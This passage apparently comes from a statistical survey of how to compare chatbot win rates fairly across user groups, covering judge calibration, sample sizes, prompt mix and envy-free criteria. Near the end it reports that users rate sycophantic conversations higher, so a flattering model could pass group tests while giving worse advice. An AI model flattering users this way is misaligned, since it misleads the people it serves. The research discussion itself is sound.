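With a judge this poor, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than a simple average of the human votes. PPI++ is more precise than that average, but only by about as much as collecting 70 to 80 more votes per group would achieve. Most of the precision still comes from the human votes, so a language model can't replace them for a group with very few.

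### One calibration for both groups

Collecting labels from every group costs money, so evaluators have a strong incentive to calibrate the judge once and use the result for all groups. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator, unlike PPI, stays accurate when the true win rate differs between the calibration set and the data it is applied to. Win rates may well differ between groups, so the estimator suits this use if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group as in the calibration set.

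The lopsided example violates that requirement. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of labels from g and h, the estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75. The corrected win rates are then (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 90%, for g and (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 30%, for h. The correction widens the gap from 30 points to 60, although the true gap is zero. If all the labels came from g, which might be larger and easier to recruit from, the corrected win rates would be 60% for g and 0% for h.

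Shared PPI is less dangerous here, but it doesn't help either. The pooled labels give 55% for the judge and 60% for the users, so the evaluator adds 5 points to both groups and gets 75% and 45%, which leaves the false 30-point gap unchanged.

Fiedler shows with real data that a shared calibration can do this kind of damage. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Two judges marked the answers right or wrong, and an answer key showed which were actually right. In biology, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of that difference.

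| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead. The shared calibration increased the error, and its confidence intervals excluded zero, which made the wrong result look reliable. The judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false certainty, but their intervals were roughly 100 points wide. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it overstated the difference about threefold.

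In maths, the judges were better and more even, and the two models were nearly tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. A shared calibration still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals again excluded zero.

Fiedler's study compared answers from different models rather than answers given to different users, and its judges graded answers one at a time. Applying its finding to user groups is therefore an inference, but the arithmetic is fairly safe to carry over because the formula only needs two sets of verdicts with different error rates. The studies of languages and cultures only partly show how much error rates differ between real user groups.

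Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. That check is not enough for groups, because J can be the same in both while sensitivity and specificity differ. In the lopsided example, J is 0.5 in both groups, yet the shared calibration produces a false gap of 60 points. Evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, with confidence intervals, and share a calibration only if both figures are close across groups.

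All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct, so it matters who provides them. If young crowdworkers label the comparisons for a group of older users, the correction will make the judge agree with those crowdworkers.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a partial remedy for samples that don't match the target group. They train one model to predict a person's rating from that person's characteristics, the text and a role-playing judge's rating. A second model gives more weight to the human ratings that best represent the target group. The combined estimate is valid if either model is good enough. In tests with simulated raters and judges, partly built on real datasets such as PRISM, role-played ratings alone did not give trustworthy confidence intervals. The combined estimate gave trustworthy intervals under a wider range of conditions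 than earlier methods did.

The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text alike, whether or not they are in the sample. The sample must also include some people who resemble the target group. If no older users took part, there are no ratings from them to weight more heavily, and the estimate depends on the first model's predictions about them.

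## Sample size, prompts and participants in group comparisons

Votes from a group's own members avoid the judge's errors, but the limited number of comparisons, the choice of prompts and the mix of participants can each create or hide a gap in win rates between two groups.

### How many comparisons a gap needs

With n independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 98/√n percentage points. The gap between the win rates of two groups with n comparisons each has a margin 1.4 times as wide, because both win rates are uncertain.

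| Comparisons in each group | Margin on one win rate | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,848 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |

The smallest demographic group in the study by Petrova and colleagues supplied 1,848 comparisons across 28 models. Each model appeared about 132 times on average, which gives a margin of error of 8.5 points on its average win rate, compared with 2.3 points if all the comparisons had involved the same two models. Each pair of models was compared fewer than five times on average. Partial pooling narrows the margins somewhat.

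Someone planning a study needs to know how many comparisons would reveal a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / gap²

comparisons, with the gap written as a fraction. A 10-point gap takes about 390 comparisons in each group and a 5-point gap about 1,570. If a language model with a judge quality of 0.5 casts the votes, and errs equally in both groups, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 2.5 and takes about 6,280.

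Testing whether a single win rate differs from 50% takes far fewer judgments than comparing two groups. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a 90% chance of detecting a difference takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance from 50%. A win rate of 55% therefore takes about 1,050 judgments. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap between two groups, evaluators need about 2,100 judgments in each group, or four times as many in total. Evaluators with enough votes to rank two models can easily have too few to compare groups.

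Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, which is risky. If m wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, the formula gives a sample size of 731 judgments, but the true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Planning for the smallest gap that would matter is safer.

Lee points out that an inconclusive comparison between models is not evidence that they are equal, and the same applies to win rates across user groups. An evaluator needs about 1,710 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that two groups' win rates are within 5 points of each other, even if the true gap is zero.

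Comparing candidates through a reference model increases the number of prompts needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider two candidates where one does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting that difference takes 617 such prompts, which means a total of 1,012 to 1,372 depending on the reference, compared with the 750 in Arena-Hard 2.0. An evaluator who wants a dependable ranking for each group would need a total in that range from every group.

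### Repeated voters and many subgroups

All these figures assume independent comparisons. Two votes by one person are usually more alike than votes by two different people, so the second adds less information. If each person votes k times, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the number of votes required grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With ten votes per user and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 4,400 votes in each group instead of 1,570. If each user votes for the same model every time, ρ is 1 and twenty votes from one user give no more information than a single vote.

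*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, or 25 each. If the correlation between one person's ratings (ρ) were 0.2, these would give as much information about differences in group averages as about 4,700 independent ratings. Petrova and colleagues also let people take part more than once, but few seem to have done so, since 23,404 participants made only about 24,000 comparisons.

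Prompts can repeat too. A thousand people voting on the same 50 prompts give a precise win rate for those prompts, but not for others they might write. If both groups judge the same pairs of answers, some of the variation between prompts cancels out in the difference between their win rates.

A study that compares many groups is also likely to find some gaps by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Evaluators can require stronger evidence from each test, but they then need more data. With ten tests, the simplest correction raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 5-point gap from 1,570 to about 2,660 per group.

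The worst-group win rate has a related problem, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates is usually too low. Suppose ten groups all prefer m exactly half the time. With 200 comparisons per group, the lowest observed win rate will average about 45%, and with 50 per group it will average 39%. Testing a model on more groups, or with fewer comparisons per group, therefore makes it look less fair. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the data to find the worst-off group and the other half to estimate its win rate.

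### When groups ask for different things

Suppose m wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 50% on requests for advice, in both groups. If 80% of group g's prompts are about coding and the rest ask for advice, m's win rate in g is 66%. If only 20% of group h's prompts are about coding, m's win rate in h is 54%. This 12-point gap comes entirely from what the groups ask, so collecting more votes won't remove it.

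To take out the effect of prompt mix, an evaluator can reweight each group's results to a common mix:

adjusted W_g = sum over prompt types of (share of the type in the common mix × m's win rate on that type in g)

With half coding and half advice, the adjusted win rate is 60% in both groups.

The choice of common mix matters if the groups' win rates also differ within a type. Suppose m's win rates in g are still 70% on coding and 50% on the other type, but in h they are 60% on both. With 80% coding, m does better in g, by 66% to 60%. With 20% coding, it does better in h, by 60% to 54%. Since neither mix is neutral, evaluators should publish the win rate for each type as well.

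Reweighting also reduces precision. If h supplies 200 coding comparisons and 800 about advice, giving the two types equal weight leaves the 1,000 comparisons with the precision of about 640. If h never asks about coding, there are no coding comparisons to reweight. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their topics, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical assistance. At that rate, their smallest group would have had about 44 such conversations, spread over all the models.

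The unadjusted gap is the right one to report when comparing how often each group prefers m in its own use. An organisation about to replace r should know that people in h, who mostly want advice, will prefer the new answers less often than people in g. The adjusted gap is right for checking whether the groups react differently to the same kinds of request. Both gaps leave out requests that people have given up making, such as coding questions from members of h who stopped asking them because the answers were poor.

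*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice of average should depend on the claim being made. An average over all votes gives more weight to the types of prompt people use most often, while an average over prompt types counts each type equally. A benchmark that gives every group the same prompts removes differences in prompt mix, but those prompts may not resemble what either group asks. Lee recommends curated prompts when votes are scarce, because results vary less from one prompt to the next. However, curated prompts make the win rate a poorer guide to everyday use.

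### Who votes and where the group boundaries lie

Arena's voters choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, so they are probably keener on technology than most people their age. This can hide a gap between age groups. Suppose people who are keen on technology prefer m 70% of the time and everyone else prefers it 50% of the time, whatever their age. If 90% of the voters in each age group are keen, m's win rate is 68% in both groups. But if 60% of all young people and 20% of all older people are keen, the true win rates are 62% for young people and 54% for older people.

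Petrova and colleagues recruited paid participants instead, but their census weights can't correct for participants who are unrepresentative of their group. Older people who join a paid online panel are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and weighting by age doesn't change the win rate among older participants. Correcting for this would require weighting within the age group, for example by education or computer experience. The study did not stratify its sample by education or income.

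The boundaries between groups also affect the measured gap. The oldest group in that study starts at 55, so it combines people in mid-career with people in their eighties. Suppose there are four equally sized age bands, and m wins 60% of comparisons among people aged 18–34, 35–49 and 50–64, but 40% among those aged 65 and over. Splitting the users at 50 gives a gap of 10 points, while splitting them at 65 gives a gap of 20. An evaluator who picks the boundary after seeing the votes can therefore choose which gap to report.

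Combining traits quickly makes groups too small. Brodkey and colleagues note that K overlapping groups can have up to 2^K intersections. Six yes-or-no traits would divide their 3,369 coffee tasters into as many as 64 groups, averaging 53 people each. Their method avoids this split. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Adding another large, overlapping group therefore requires much less additional data than adding a tiny one.

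### A close reading of MaxMin-RLHF

These limits affect an influential result from 2024, *MaxMin-RLHF*. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's preferences, so a large group's preferences can outweigh a small group's. The MaxMin method fits a reward model to each group, then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

The main experiment used simulated users and no human participants. The researchers created three pairs of groups by giving GPT-4 one-line instructions, such as to prefer answers that an elementary school student could easily understand. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the resulting win rates alongside those of ordinary RLHF trained on various ratios of majority to minority users.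 The second group in each pair is the minority.

| Training | Simple | PhD-level | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.50% | 60.00% | 54.50% | 56.00% | 57.78% | 55.56% |
| Ordinary, 1:1 | 56.00% | 51.97% | 53.73% | 54.00% | 55.85% | 52.62% |
| Ordinary, 2:1 | 57.78% | 44.00% | 55.55% | 51.72% | 55.56% | 48.89% |
| Ordinary, 6:1 | 54.81% | 48.00% | 52.14% | 49.40% | 58.06% | 46.67% |
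| Ordinary, 10:1 | 55.11% | 45.08% | 53.96% | 45.98% | 56.00% | 45.00% |

With 50 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 points for each figure and about 20 points for the difference between two figures. No two figures in the table differ by that much. Under MaxMin, the gaps within the three pairs are only 1.5 to 2.5 points, but the true gaps could easily be 10 points or more in either direction, so these results don't establish parity.

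The number of comparisons is unclear. A figure of 57.78% can't be a share of 50 comparisons, even with ties counted as half. It would fit 26 wins out of 45, which could happen if the researchers dropped five ties. Several judgments per prompt would narrow the margins of error somewhat, but there would still be only 50 prompts.

The pattern across the three pairs is better evidence than any single figure. MaxMin has the highest minority win rate in all three, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the five methods were equally good. Its average minority win rate is 57%, compared with 45% for ordinary RLHF at 10:1, and this 12-point difference is just larger than its margin of error of 11 points. Its advantage over training on equal numbers is 4 points and could be chance. In a test of the reward model for the first pair, accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to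 42% as the ratio rose from 1:1 to 10:1, which also supports the paper's criticism of ordinary RLHF.

So the paper has reasonable evidence that when two simulated groups have opposite preferences and one is much larger, training with a single reward model serves the smaller group poorly and MaxMin does better, but it has no evidence that any group of people benefits. Every simulated user in a group followed the same instruction, so the groups had none of the internal disagreement that real ones have. GPT-4 simulated the users and also judged the responses, so a mistaken idea of what a PhD student wants would affect both the training and the test. Even exact parity between groups in win rates against Tulu2-7B would show only that the new model serves them as unequally as Tulu2-7B does.

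### Smaller minorities and real group members

*SharedRep-RLHF* (September 2025) found that MaxMin works poorly when the minority supplies less than about a fifth of the training data. It proposes using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how that group differs.

Each group here is a formula for scoring responses. For film reviews, the majority's formula rewards brevity, while the minority's gives 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For maths problems, both formulas give 20% of the weight to correctness. The other 80% goes to brevity in the majority's formula and to step-by-step explanation in the minority's. The table shows the minority's win rates against a reference model trained directly on the formulas, so rates below 50% are unsurprising.

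| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

SharedRep does better in every test on reviews. In maths, it does better when the minority is small, but 6 to 9 points worse when the minority share is 15% or 20%. In a further experiment on dialogue, it is ahead by only 1 or 2 points.

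MaxMin's win rate in maths falls from 19.9% to 4.9% when the minority's share rises from 1% to 5%. More data from a group shouldn't make a model serve it worse, so the drop probably reflects differences between training runs. A margin of error based on the number of comparisons doesn't include those differences, because it covers only one trained model. Researchers who want to show that a training method is fairer need to repeat the training several times.

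Because the formulas give every answer a known score, the paper also lets us check how well win rates measure benefit. On reviews with a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the majority's average score from 0.445 to 0.693, yet the majority's win rate fell from 26.7% to 21.3%. The paper suggests that MaxMin's higher majority win rates may indicate bias towards the majority, although it treats higher minority win rates as a success. The average scores are better evidence of benefit for both groups.

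Work with real group members has since become more common. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, tested their robust lotteries on HUMAINE votes. The largest ethnic group in their data cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Even if all the votes concerned the same two models, the gap between those groups would have a margin of error of 2.8 points. Quadrupling the larger group's votes would only reduce it to 2.7, so extra recruitment should go to the smallest group.

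*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* trained models on ratings from different social groups. The models behaved differently, so it matters whose ratings a developer uses. This difference doesn't show whether a group's members would prefer the model trained on their ratings, and testing that requires their votes.

Simulated users are still a poor substitute for those votes, even when researchers have examples of a real person's judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models given such examples did not predict the same person's other judgments significantly better than a rule that always guesses the person's most frequent answer.

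### Measuring the noise floor

Evaluators can test a whole procedure by running it on cases with no relevant difference. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) calls the gap that still appears the *noise floor*. The paper examines stereotypes rather than win rates. Ten open models rated the likelihood of a stereotyped sentence compared with a counter-stereotyped one, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The 362 test items were in English, with machine translations into seven other languages.

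The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language, by between 0.007 in Spanish and 0.030 in Hindi. When Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, the average score changed by about 0.008. The Spanish difference is no larger than that, so it may reflect the wording of the items rather than less bias in Spanish.

To test the larger differences, Kumar compared each translated item with its English original and randomly flipped the signs of the changes 20,000 times. If language made no difference, the actual average change should be similar to the averages after flipping. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain. To check the test's sensitivity, Kumar also added artificial shifts to the data. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but one of 0.02 in only 19%. Reliably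 detecting the smaller shift would take about 850 items per language.

A difference above the noise floor can still be misleading. The models' preferences had a lower average on translated items than on English ones because more of them cancelled out, so the lower average was not evidence of less bias. The preferences on translated items were about as strong as in English but followed a different pattern.

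To see how large a gap in win rates chance alone can produce, the evaluator can shuffle the group labels among participants, keeping each person's votes together, and recalculate the gap many times. With 200 independent comparisons in each of two groups, the gap will average about 4 points in size even if the groups do not differ. With 50 in each, it will average 8 points, over three times the largest gap within a pair that *MaxMin-RLHF* reports for its own method.

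Another check is to compare a model with itself. If the evaluator generates two answers to each prompt with r and labels one of them as the candidate's, the win rate should be about 50% in every group. A win rate clearly different from 50% in one group would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as always showing the candidate's answer first to people who tend to pick the first answer. The evaluator can also switch a known number of votes in one group and see how often the analysis detects the change.

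None of these checks will detect an unrepresentative sample, because shuffling the labels leaves the same people in the data. With enough votes, a gap caused by prompt mix would also pass every check, including the 12-point gap between the group that mostly asks about coding and the group that mostly wants advice.

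## Fairness claims that need no common scale between groups

With enough votes from the right people, an evaluator can precisely measure the gap between two groups' win rates. To interpret that gap as a difference in benefit, the evaluator must still assume that gains have the same scale in both groups, which votes can't confirm. Some fairness criteria avoid this assumption because they rely only on how members of one group choose between answers.

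| Criterion | Claim | What must be comparable between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate parity | Every group gains equally from m | Sizes of gains |
| Highest worst-group win rate | The group that gains least gains as much as possible | Sizes of gains |
| Majority in every group | Most people in each group prefer m to the model it replaces | Nothing |
| Envy-freeness | No group prefers the answers another group gets | Nothing |
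| Small shortfall | No group has an available alternative that it would choose by a wide margin | Nothing |

### The case for parity and for the worst-off group

The argument for parity is that every group should have an equal say. A developer who maximises the pooled win rate can neglect a small group because its votes barely change the average, and parity prevents this. Parity also counts each vote once, however strongly the voter feels, so nobody has to decide whose needs matter more.

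Equal win rates show that two groups gained equally over the reference model only if a given win rate corresponds to the same gain in both groups. They show that the model serves both groups equally well only if, in addition, the reference model serves both equally well. A developer can also equalize win rates by giving worse answers to the group with the higher win rate, without helping either group.

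The case for the worst-group win rate comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which *MaxMin-RLHF* states as the principle that society should maximise the minimum utility of its members. Unlike an average, this rule does not let a small gain for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. But to apply it, a developer must know who is worst off.

That paper's method trains for the group with the lowest reward, but the zero point of each group's reward model is arbitrary. Suppose the current answers score 2 for group g and 3 for group h, so the method trains for g. Subtracting 2 from all of h's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but the method would then train for h.

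*SharedRep-RLHF* proves that, in its setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose scores differ least between answers. A reward model fitted to inconsistent votes also tends to give answers similar scores. The method could therefore wrongly classify a group that votes carelessly as one that the language model serves badly.

### A majority in every group

An organisation that wants to replace r with m can ask members of each group to compare the two, and go ahead only if m wins more than half the comparisons in every group. The result doesn't depend on the zero point or units of anyone's utility. If the members of a group have the same utilities, it also doesn't depend on how consistently they choose, because random mistakes move a win rate towards 50% but not past it.

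Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar test for automated decisions, such as loan approvals, in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. They start from a rule that approves an equal share of every group. Another rule has *preferred impact* if it approves at least as many people in each group as the equal rule does. They took the idea from bargaining theory, where each side accepts a deal only if the deal leaves it at least as well off as having no deal.

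For chatbots, r is the natural fallback, but a majority preferring m to r is a weaker result than an improvement for the group. Approving more loans and refusing none harms no applicant, whereas a model that wins 60% of a group's votes may be worse for the other 40%. *MixDPO* (2026) warns that common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones in training data, and the same can happen in a vote within each group. In the earlier example where 60 people gain 1 point and 40 lose 5, m wins the majority even though the losses are larger than the gains.

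Most of a group's votes can go to m even when most of its members prefer r. Suppose 40% of the group prefer m and always vote for it, while the other 60% slightly prefer r and vote for it only 55% of the time. Then m wins 67% of the votes.

Losses can also build up over several updates. If an organisation updates its model five times, each time with the support of 80% of every group, the updates might disappoint everyone once or the same fifth of users every time. To find out which, the organisation would have to track the same people's votes across updates.

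Requiring a statistically clear majority in every group is a hard test to pass. With a true win rate of 55% in each group and about 1,050 votes per group, m has a 90% chance of showing a clear majority in any one group, but only a 35% chance of doing so in all of ten independent groups. The organisation could instead block an update only when some group clearly prefers r, but small groups would then seldom have enough votes to block one.

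### Would one group rather have another group's answers?

Economists call a division of goods *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Zafar and colleagues applied this idea to groups. Under their criterion of *preferred treatment*, no group would receive more favourable decisions if the system treated its members as members of another group.

*Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) applies envy-freeness to individuals rather than groups. In its example, Alice gets a credit card with a lower annual fee than Bob's. That is fair if Bob prefers his own card, perhaps because its rewards suit him better. Nobody has to work out whether Alice benefits more from her card than Bob does from his.

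For a chatbot, write m_g for the model as it serves group g, including any use it makes of profiles or past conversations. The service is envy-free between g and h if

W_g(m_g, m_h) ≥ 50% and W_h(m_h, m_g) ≥ 50%

Only members of g vote in the first comparison, and only members of h in the second. A service that gives everyone the same answers to the same prompts passes automatically, so the test is useful only when the service treats groups differently, which may happen because it remembers users, guesses who they are or sends them to different models. Evaluators could also test languages this way, for example by having a Polish speaker compare the model's usual Polish answer with a careful human translation of its English answer to the same question.

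An experiment on a personalised service could run as follows:

1. Recruit people from both groups who agree to share their chatbot profiles, and ask them to write prompts of the kind they normally use.
2. Answer each prompt with the user's own profile and again with the profile of someone in the other group.
3. Produce a third answer with the profile of a different person in the user's own group.
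4. Remove names and other details that reveal whose profile the model used.
5. Show the answers in pairs, in random order, and ask the user which one they prefer.
6. Calculate the win rate of the user's own version against the other group's version, separately for g and h. A rate clearly below 50% shows envy.

The third answer is needed because a person's own profile contains facts about them, which gives the answer written for it an advantage unrelated to their group. That advantage could hide worse treatment of the group. Comparing the answers written for the two strangers removes it. If members of g usually prefer the answer written for a stranger in h to the one written for a stranger in g, the service is giving h something that g also wants.

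Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Less Is Personal*. They replaced items in a user's history with other people's items, matched on features such as topic and length, to see whether an item helped because it was personal or just because it was a good example. However, they measured how well a model predicted a known reference output, not which answer users preferred.

OpenAI has produced pairs of answers that would suit an envy test. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had models answer the same real prompts for users with different first names, such as Mary and John. They found no significant difference in quality between genders or races, and a language model flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. In an envy test, users would see such pairs and choose the answer they wanted.

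In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 users from 52 countries to compare four versions of Llama without telling them which was which. After seeing one response from each, users chose the version tuned to their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, the version tuned to everyone's ratings 28.5%, the generic model 22.0%, and the version given a description of them in its prompt 17.7%.

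The study did not test envy between users because it had no version tuned to somebody else. But its results imply that participants would choose the generic model over the one with their own description about 56% of the time. If a company used such descriptions for only some of its users, those users would envy the rest. Much of the preference for the generic model came from length, because the models with descriptions wrote shorter answers.

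*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit for envy, which means preferring another user's recommendations to one's own. The audit sometimes shows a user the recommendations meant for someone else, and limits how much this can worsen the user's experience. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, it samples 41 users and tries each with the recommendations of 75 others, however many users the system has. If it finds no envy, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of users would each clearly prefer the recommendations of no more than 10% of other users to their own.

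Do and colleagues also simulated what happens when a system tries to give all users equal utility. On music data, this cut total utility by 10% and left 61% of users envious. Giving each user their best recommendations left nobody envious, although some users still got higher utility than others.

Their method audits individuals, and they leave the general definition for groups open. The win-rate version given here, like any majority vote, can overlook members who differ from the majority. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles improved the average fit to groups for five of seven models by pulling answers towards what is typical of the group. Most members may therefore prefer their own group's answers while an untypical member would be better off with the other group's. Balcan and colleagues object to group criteria in general because such criteria can allow outcomes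 that are plainly unfair to individuals.

Envy-freeness can also hold when everyone gets poor answers. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites work by Holcombe showing that envy-freeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Checking whether a group could have had better answers requires comparing its answers with ones that nobody currently gets.

### What each group could have had

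For each group, the evaluator can find the available model that most often beats the one the group gets, and measure the margin:

shortfall of g = highest value of 2W_g(a, m_g) − 1 among the available models a

If group g's favourite alternative beats its current model 65% of the time, the shortfall is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If no alternative wins more than half the comparisons, the shortfall is zero. Unlike envy, a shortfall can appear even when everyone gets the same answers. Brodkey and colleagues call this quantity *exploitability* and define it for lotteries over answers as well as for single answers.

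Their training method guarantees an upper limit on every group's shortfall at once. Unlike their guarantee about utility, this one doesn't assume that people choose by a Bradley–Terry rule. The limit is loose at practical sample sizes. With four answers, six groups and 40,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them from g, their formula limits g's shortfall to 0.47 with 95% confidence, so another answer could still win 74% of the time against what g gets. If the evaluator only wants to check an existing service, 10,000 direct votes on one alternative would give that alternative's win rate to within a percentage point.

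Shortfalls can't be compared across groups as amounts of benefit. A shortfall of 0.30 in group g and 0.10 in group h doesn't mean that g is losing more benefit, because h's members may care much more about the outcome or choose less consistently. The robust lottery of Khalaf and colleagues minimises the largest shortfall in any group. This is a reasonable way to count votes, but it may not help the group that loses the most benefit.

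### Three criteria and three winners

In an invented example, three models adapt their answers to the user's group. Within each group, all members have the same utilities and choose by a Bradley–Terry rule.

| Model | Win rate against r in g | Win rate against r in h | g prefers its own answers to h's | h prefers its own answers to g's | Criterion that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 40% | 65% | Win-rate parity |
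| B | 80% | 65% | 70% | 40% | Highest worst-group win rate |
| C | 75% | 55% | 70% | 60% | Envy-freeness |

Model A satisfies parity, but group g would prefer the answers A gives to group h. Giving g those answers would raise g's win rate from 60% to 69% without making h worse off, but it would break parity.

Both groups prefer model B to model C, g by 57% to 43% and h by 60% to 40%, so it would be a mistake to choose C just because it is the only envy-free model.

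Members of h envy g under model B because they prefer the answers it gives to g, so the developer can improve on B by giving those answers to everyone. This raises the win rate in h from 65% to 74% and keeps it at 80% in g. Nobody then has reason to envy anyone, and neither group prefers any other answers in the example, so both shortfalls are zero. The developer can work this out without knowing whether a win is worth more in g or in h.

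### Fairness criteria for reward models

Some researchers apply fairness criteria to the reward model rather than to the finished chatbot. They measure how well the reward model predicts each group's choices. Prediction accuracy needs no reference model, unlike a win rate, which is how often people choose m's answers over r's. If g and h always want opposite answers, a reward model that knows the user's group can predict both groups' choices perfectly, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will still disappoint one group.

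*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adapts *demographic parity*, a standard criterion that usually requires a system to make favourable decisions at the same rate in every group. In this version, the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answers people chose must be the same in every group.

A perfect reward model can fail a test that requires it to give chosen answers the same average probability in each group, if one group's choices are harder to predict. Suppose every pair of answers splits group g's votes 90 to 10 and group h's votes 65 to 35. A reward model that predicts these shares exactly gives the chosen answer an average probability of 0.82 in g and about 0.55 in h. It could make the two averages equal only by predicting g's choices less accurately.

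Choi and colleagues mainly tested whether their method reduced stereotyping and toxicity. With the demographic parity constraint, the bias score of Gemma 2 2B on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8. This is good evidence of less stereotyping, but it doesn't show whether any group liked the answers better.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a reward model agreed with the choices of three simulated groups of 20 raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served 40.3%, a gap of 15.9 percentage points. Training a separate reward model for each cluster of similar preferences reduced the gap to 9.6 points.

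The smaller gap is weak evidence of greater fairness. The test set had roughly 80 comparisons per group, so the margin of error on a gap is about 15 points. The researchers also made two groups follow their stated preferences 85% of the time and the third only 80%, so even a perfect reward model would leave a gap of about 5 points.

The changes within groups are more convincing. Agreement rose by 28 and 33 points in two groups and by 7 in the third, which went from best served to worst served. *PAFO* (2026) aims for this kind of improvement, raising accuracy for minority groups while preserving it for the majority. A developer can check for such improvement without deciding whether a point of accuracy is worth the same to everyone.

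### When a group expects little

A group may be content with poor answers because it has never had better ones. This is a serious objection to satisfaction ratings, but a weaker one to side-by-side choices. If low expectations make someone rate every answer two points higher, their choice between two answers stays the same. An envy test also shows people the answers another group gets, so they don't have to imagine them.

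Comparing two answers doesn't reveal what both leave out. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini included 86.5% of the useful items without a user profile, but only 46.9% with one. Two personalised answers could therefore omit the same option without the user noticing. Also showing the user an answer written without a profile would reveal some of these omissions.

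People may also have learned to want less. Someone who has often received long, unreliable answers may prefer short ones even when a long one would now be better. To test this, researchers could give a random half of a group the other group's service for a month, then repeat the comparison with everyone. If that half now chose the other service's answers more often than the rest of the group did, the group's earlier satisfaction with its own service would partly reflect what it was used to.

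There is some evidence that experience doesn't change people's wishes much. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written about their ideal chatbot two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32%. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and a general wish for accurate or friendly answers could stay the same even if someone's expectations changed a lot.

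Well-informed users can still prefer answers that don't help them. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after adjusting for length. A model that gives everyone sycophantic answers could win a majority in each group, cause no envy and leave no shortfall while giving people worse advice.

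## Ratings and outcomes as measures of how well each group is served

A model can pass every test based on users' choices between two models and still give one group much worse answers than another. To find out how well it serves each group, an evaluator has to ask users to rate its answers or check what users achieve with them.
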